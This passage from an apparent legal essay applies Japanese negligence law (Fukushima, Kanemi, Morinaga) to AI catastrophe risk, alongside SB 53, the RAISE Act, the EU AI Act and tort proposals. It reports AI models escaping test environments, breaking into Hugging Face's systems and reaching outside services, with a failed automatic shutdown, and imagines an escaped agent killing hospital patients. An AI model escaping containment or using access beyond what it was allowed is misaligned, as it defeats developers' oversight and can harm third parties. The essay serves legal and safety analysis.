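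Fujiki had once taken a stricter view. Shi quotes a 1957 article in which he argued that a person storing gunpowder is negligent only if they could have foreseen something that might set it off, not just because gunpowder can explode. Later, Fujiki became more concerned about dangers that nobody yet understood. Builders often make structures stronger than their calculations require, in case they have missed something, and Fujiki thought the law could demand similar margins elsewhere. For example, a company that wants people to try a new species of fish knows that the fish could be harmful in ways it cannot predict. The question is how much testing it should do first.

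The judges at the Morinaga retrial adopted most of this theory. They held that a vague unease normally justifies only light precautions, while a more specific danger can justify heavy ones. This resembles the cost-benefit test, because even a faint warning can justify a cheap precaution.

Most courts have rejected the theory. In a 1976 case about an electric scalpel, the Sapporo High Court said that the theory could extend criminal negligence without limit, as Maeda recounts in a 2016 article. Almost any activity can make somebody uneasy. Shi adds that the Morinaga judges were vague about the harm as well as its probability. They reasoned from the chance that a box contained something unexpected, which is very different from foreseeing that babies would die. One critic also doubted that the precaution was so light, since removing the unease completely might have meant testing every delivery.

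In practice, the difference between the theories can be small. In 1968 a chemical called PCB leaked from a heating pipe into rice oil made by the company Kanemi and poisoned many people. Few people then knew how toxic PCB was. The trial court still found the harm foreseeable because people would normally be wary of an industrial chemical getting into food. The appeal court said it required specific foreseeability, but found this requirement met because the defendant could have foreseen the pipe corroding. Maeda concludes that the theories differ only in what must be foreseeable and to what degree.

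Funayama, a former student of Fujiki, argued in a co-written book that the theory would make it possible to punish those responsible for the Fukushima accident. The 2008 calculation was certainly enough to make someone uneasy. As the retrial judges described the theory, that unease would most naturally support light duties, such as reporting the calculation or sealing doors. A court could demand more because a nuclear accident is so grave, but the theory doesn't clearly indicate how much more. The cost-benefit test gives better guidance on this because it requires the court to compare the burden with the risk.

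The legal scholar Nobuhiko Furukawa criticised the TEPCO judgment for a related reason. He argued that courts should use what the defendants could have foreseen to decide which precaution was necessary. The District Court instead started with a shutdown and asked how foreseeable the danger had to be to require one. The designated lawyers' choice of argument partly excused this, but a court that starts with the heaviest precaution can easily overlook whether the warning was strong enough to require a lighter one.

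### Rules that do not wait for a disaster

Even under the sense-of-danger theory, nobody is guilty of negligence causing death unless someone dies. An endangerment offence punishes dangerous conduct whether or not it causes harm. Japan's Food Sanitation Act, for example, prohibited selling toxic or harmful food, or making, importing or storing it for sale. In an appeal judgment published by the Courts of Japan, the judges noted that someone could sell food they knew to be harmful without injuring anyone, if the poison was weak or the customers ate too little.

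Such an offence can deter people from taking rare risks much better. If inspectors had a 1 in 10 chance each year of discovering the offence and the penalty was one month in prison, the expected punishment would be about 73 hours a year, compared with about four hours for the executive who faces five years after a 1 in 10,000 disaster. Hindsight would also distort the court's judgment less, because no disaster would have happened.

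The offence is hard to define. Legislators can prohibit toxic food because people broadly understand what that means, but an offence of "running a nuclear plant dangerously" would leave the court with the same dispute about probability. Legislators would also have to decide whether carelessness is enough for guilt. In the food case, the lower court thought that the law could not prevent danger properly unless it covered careless sellers. The appeal judges saw some merit in this but said that an offence limited to people who knew the food was harmful would still be useful. For catastrophic risks, a similarly narrow offence would cover people who knowingly accept the danger, while regulators would deal with honest mistakes.

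A duty to report, like the one Justice Kusano described, is easier to define. If failing to report were itself an offence, prosecutors would not need to prove what the government would have done with the information. The law could require operators to report any calculation by qualified engineers which estimates that a flood could rise above the level of a plant's main buildings. That requirement alone would give companies another reason not to commission calculations, so the law should also require them to update their estimates regularly.

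Licensing can deal with risks that are hard to define in a criminal offence. A regulator can require an operator to show that a plant is safe, without having to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it is dangerous. It can apply the same standard to every plant, including those that would never have had an accident. TEPCO's safety recheck was a weak version of this. The Tokyo High Court described it as a voluntary exercise outside the legal process of regulation, which did not reopen the plant's licence. Making the recheck a condition of the licence would have given the regulator more power, but officials would still have had to take the Long-Term Assessment seriously enough to use it.

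## What this means for decisions that risk an AI catastrophe

Suppose a company is training an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer and carry out long tasks by itself. The agent escapes its test environment and damages the computer systems of several hospitals, and 60 patients die. Prosecutors bring negligence charges against executives who knew about earlier escapes, arguing that they should have paused training until the company had secured the environment. Any claim here about how a court would decide this invented case is an inference from the Japanese judgments.

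### Whether the harm was a realistic possibility

The defence would probably begin with the lack of precedent. The Tokyo High Court discounted the Long-Term Assessment largely because nobody had positive evidence of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and the AI executives could likewise say that no escaped agent had ever killed anyone. But the absence of past deaths is weaker evidence for AI, because capable agents have existed for only a few years, while the engineers who left out the sea off Fukushima as a tsunami source had about 400 years of records to search. A disaster with a 1 in 100 chance each year would have about a 95% chance of not happening in five years.

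Experts also disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Developers' published estimates of the risk could be part of the evidence, but a court might be as wary of them as the Tokyo High Court was of the surveys of earthquake experts.

Earlier incidents would strengthen the prosecution's case. In July 2026, models that the AI company OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards got past the controls that isolated them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. On 20 September, another OpenAI model that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents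 in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

As in the JR West case, much depends on how a court describes the earlier incidents. None of them matches "an AI agent killed hospital patients", but the Hugging Face incident matches "an agent left its test environment and entered another organisation's systems". Companies and officials were already using the broader description before the imagined deaths, so it does not come from hindsight. The TEPCO judges did not require foresight of the tsunami's actual size, so the executives in the imagined case would probably not have to foresee which systems the agent would damage. The prosecution would still have to show that deaths were a realistic result of an intrusion, and incidents that affected only computers and data are weaker evidence of that.

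The defence could reply that dozens of escapes without a death show that escapes are not very dangerous. This argument has the same weakness as the argument about the 16 probe failures before the Air France crash, because two dozen harmless escapes would be unsurprising even if one in 50 led to mass harm. The true rate could be far lower than one in 50, though, and the incidents varied too much for a simple average to be reliable.

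Executives may also have said in writing that a model is dangerous. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The rating describes what Astra can do, not how likely it is to do harm. Justice Onuki thought similarly general knowledge was not enough to convict JR West's presidents, but the presidents had no particular reason to worry about one curve among thousands. A developer that has given a single model its highest danger rating has already identified the source of the risk, so its executives could not argue that they had no reason to worry about that model in particular.

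### Alerts that look obvious afterwards

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident states that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That statement is poor evidence that anyone was negligent in July, because the investigators picked out those signals knowing what had followed. But once the company had written the lesson down, its executives could use it, and a court could fairly consider it when judging their later decisions.

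Monitoring systems could make the problem worse by producing many more warnings than TEPCO had. Suppose a system raised 2,000 alerts in the month before the hospital disaster, and one described the agent probing the limits of its environment. After the deaths, it would seem obvious that training should have been paused in response to that alert. A fair court would also ask how many of the other alerts had looked just as serious. If 200 had, pausing for each of them would have stopped training more than six times a day.

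The experiments on outcome effects tested other kinds of decisions, so applying their results to AI developers is a further inference. There is no obvious reason to expect jurors who know of 60 deaths to be less affected when the defendants ran an AI company. An expert's figure for the risk helped in the flood story, but it would be hard to supply one in an AI case because experts disagree on the figure. A maker of automated vehicles might be better protected from the bias, since it could give jurors a firm crash rate measured over many millions of kilometres.

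### What law and industry practice required

JR West's presidents benefited from the fact that no law required ATS on curves, and AI executives could make a similar argument about pauses. Senate Bill 53, California's main law on the most capable models, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it mostly lets them decide what precautions to include. The federal government has not demanded a pause either. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

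But SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it has published. If the company in the hospital case had promised to stop training after any escape, and its executives had ignored that promise, their position would be more like that of the Hotel New Japan's president, who knew that the building lacked precautions the law required. A vaguer framework would give them a better defence, so companies have a reason to promise less.

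The executives could also point to their competitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during tests. The Tokyo courts gave weight to a similar point about other power companies.

This defence would be harder for a company that had publicly called the industry's standards too low. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue certain kinds of advanced training. The next month it told governments that its own incidents showed the need for stronger safety standards across the industry. An executive who had signed such a statement could hardly cite the existing standards as proof of adequate care.

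Industry practice is also changing within months, so the date of the decision matters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that before the Hugging Face incident, the company did not monitor all the training runs in which models could use tools. By 18 August it required this monitoring for its most capable models. A court could apply the August standard to a decision made in 2027, but should not apply it to one made in June 2026.

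### The burden of stopping

The Tokyo judges required strong evidence of danger because a shutdown would have been a heavy burden. Pausing AI training may be much less of a burden, and OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can do it.

During the escape on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company at first stopped only this run, but then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports, and resumed on 1 October. In the summer it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest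 models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions.

A shutdown would have affected TEPCO's customers' electricity supply, but OpenAI's summer pause left its customer products running, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Pausing training delays a future model without interrupting a service people already use. The September pause also lasted less than two weeks, whereas TEPCO would have had to keep its reactors off for years while it built defences.

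A pause can still harm the company that makes it. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it has argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. A smaller company might not survive a long delay. The September pause was short partly because engineers knew the cause, a gap in the filtering of network traffic. If nobody understood why a model was behaving dangerously, a pause might have no clear end. And if hospitals and banks already relied on the model, withdrawing it would disrupt services that people depend on.

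As a rough guide, the cost-benefit test justifies a pause costing a hypothetical $100 million if it lowers the chance of a disaster that would cause $100 billion of harm by more than 1 in 1,000. A criminal court might demand stronger evidence than this, but it could not assume that stopping was out of the question, though it nearly was for TEPCO.

The executives would be in a weaker position if they had also rejected precautions cheaper than a pause. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. By November it was training its most advanced models without an internet connection and could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Prosecutors could accuse the executives of failing to install a working stop mechanism instead of failing to pause.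 They would then have to prove less foreseeability, and would avoid the problem that the designated lawyers created by basing their case on a shutdown.

Prosecutors would still have to prove that the precaution would have prevented the deaths. Under OpenAI's August procedures, the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore act for about an hour before anyone had to stop it. A mechanism that stops the agent within 35 seconds of an order would not help if the damage took only ten minutes.

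Causation might still be easier to prove than it was in the Air France case, because investigators could run a saved copy of the model many times in a sealed copy of its environment. If the model escaped in 30 of 100 runs without the precaution and in none of 100 runs with it, that would be strong evidence that the precaution would have worked. The result would be evidence of foreseeability only if the company could reasonably have run the same test before the disaster.

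Even then, prosecutors would have to connect the failure to particular people. An AI executive who never saw the alerts would have much the same defence as JR West's presidents or Katsumata, unless the company's rules required staff to report escapes to that executive.

### What developers must report before any harm

After the Fukushima accident, courts had to use emails, minutes and testimony to reconstruct what TEPCO had known. Several laws now require AI developers to create part of such a record before any accident.

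California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with an extremely large amount of computing power. The hospital disaster would meet this definition, which covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

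New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but it gives developers less time to report incidents than California's does, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of New York and California.

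The EU AI Act uses the broader idea of systemic risk, which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect must result from the models' wide use or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread on a large scale. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

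| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Record before any harm | Published framework and summaries of risk assessments | Published framework, similar to California's | Safety framework and a report on each model |
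| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 contains the rule closest to the duty Justice Kusano described, which was to report a hazard calculation promptly. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Under a quarterly rule, TEPCO would have had about 11 occasions to report the 2008 calculation before it did so.

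The Californian duty is weaker than Kusano's in two ways. First, it requires only a summary of the assessment, which can leave out the most alarming result. Second, Kusano's argument depended on a minister who could order TEPCO to stop using the plant. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no such power, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a prompt report would have prevented the disaster. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

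SB 53 also does not cover many near misses. While the bill was before the legislature, legislators narrowed some kinds of "critical safety incident" to those that cause harm (analysis for the California State Assembly). When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state said that the incident did not meet the threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The EU code comes closer to covering such cases, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

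These laws could make it harder for executives to protect themselves by not looking for danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what rules to make. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, which could reveal warnings that managers left out of official summaries.

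The wording of the reports might also matter in a criminal trial. Because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable", a company that reports one has come close to admitting foreseeability. A Japanese court would not have to treat the harm as foreseeable, since SB 53 does not say how probable it must be and the TEPCO judges required a realistic possibility. Even so, company lawyers might encourage staff to write less candid assessments. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by limiting the use of honest reports against the people who write them, while still allowing prosecutors to use them against executives who read them and do nothing.

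### Charging developers for near misses

Civil law could give AI developers a reason to be careful before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Weil points out that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for any company to compensate. Tort law, which lets people sue for harm that others have caused them, therefore gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for this risk when an AI system causes a smaller, related harm that the developer can pay for.

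Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model carries a 1 in a million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 million, but the developer would go bankrupt long before paying $10 trillion. The release also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident with the same cause. If courts add $1 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer faces an expected charge of $10 million before the release, equal to the expected loss from the disaster.

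Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and greatly restricts punitive damages. Weil would therefore also use strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm whether or not it was careless. A court applying strict liability would not have to decide what the developer should have foreseen, so hindsight bias could have less effect on the verdict. By February 2026 Weil's proposals also included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, according to a notice of a talk at Harvard College (2026).

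Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give tort law a smaller role, mainly filling gaps until governments regulate AI properly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people. But in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has limits, because courts could not reasonably hold a developer liable for progress that pushed competitors to move faster and take less care.

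The proposal would also fail to deter a catastrophe unless related minor accidents were more likely to happen first, as Weil concedes in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier harm to award damages for. Developers might also try to prevent the minor accidents in ways that don't make the disaster less likely. Weil would therefore tie the damages closely to how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the larger risk.

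Estimating that larger risk would be very difficult. In the example, a court that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million would charge $10 billion instead of $1 billion. Hindsight bias usually favours the prosecution in a trial after a disaster, but after a near miss it could favour the developer by lowering the court's estimate of the risk, because everyone in the courtroom would know that the catastrophe had not happened.

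Courts could penalize near misses only if they learned about them. A developer facing a $1 billion penalty for a minor accident would have a strong reason to conceal it, particularly if the accident affected only its own systems. Weil's proposal would therefore work better alongside a duty to report near misses, with penalties for concealment much larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million.
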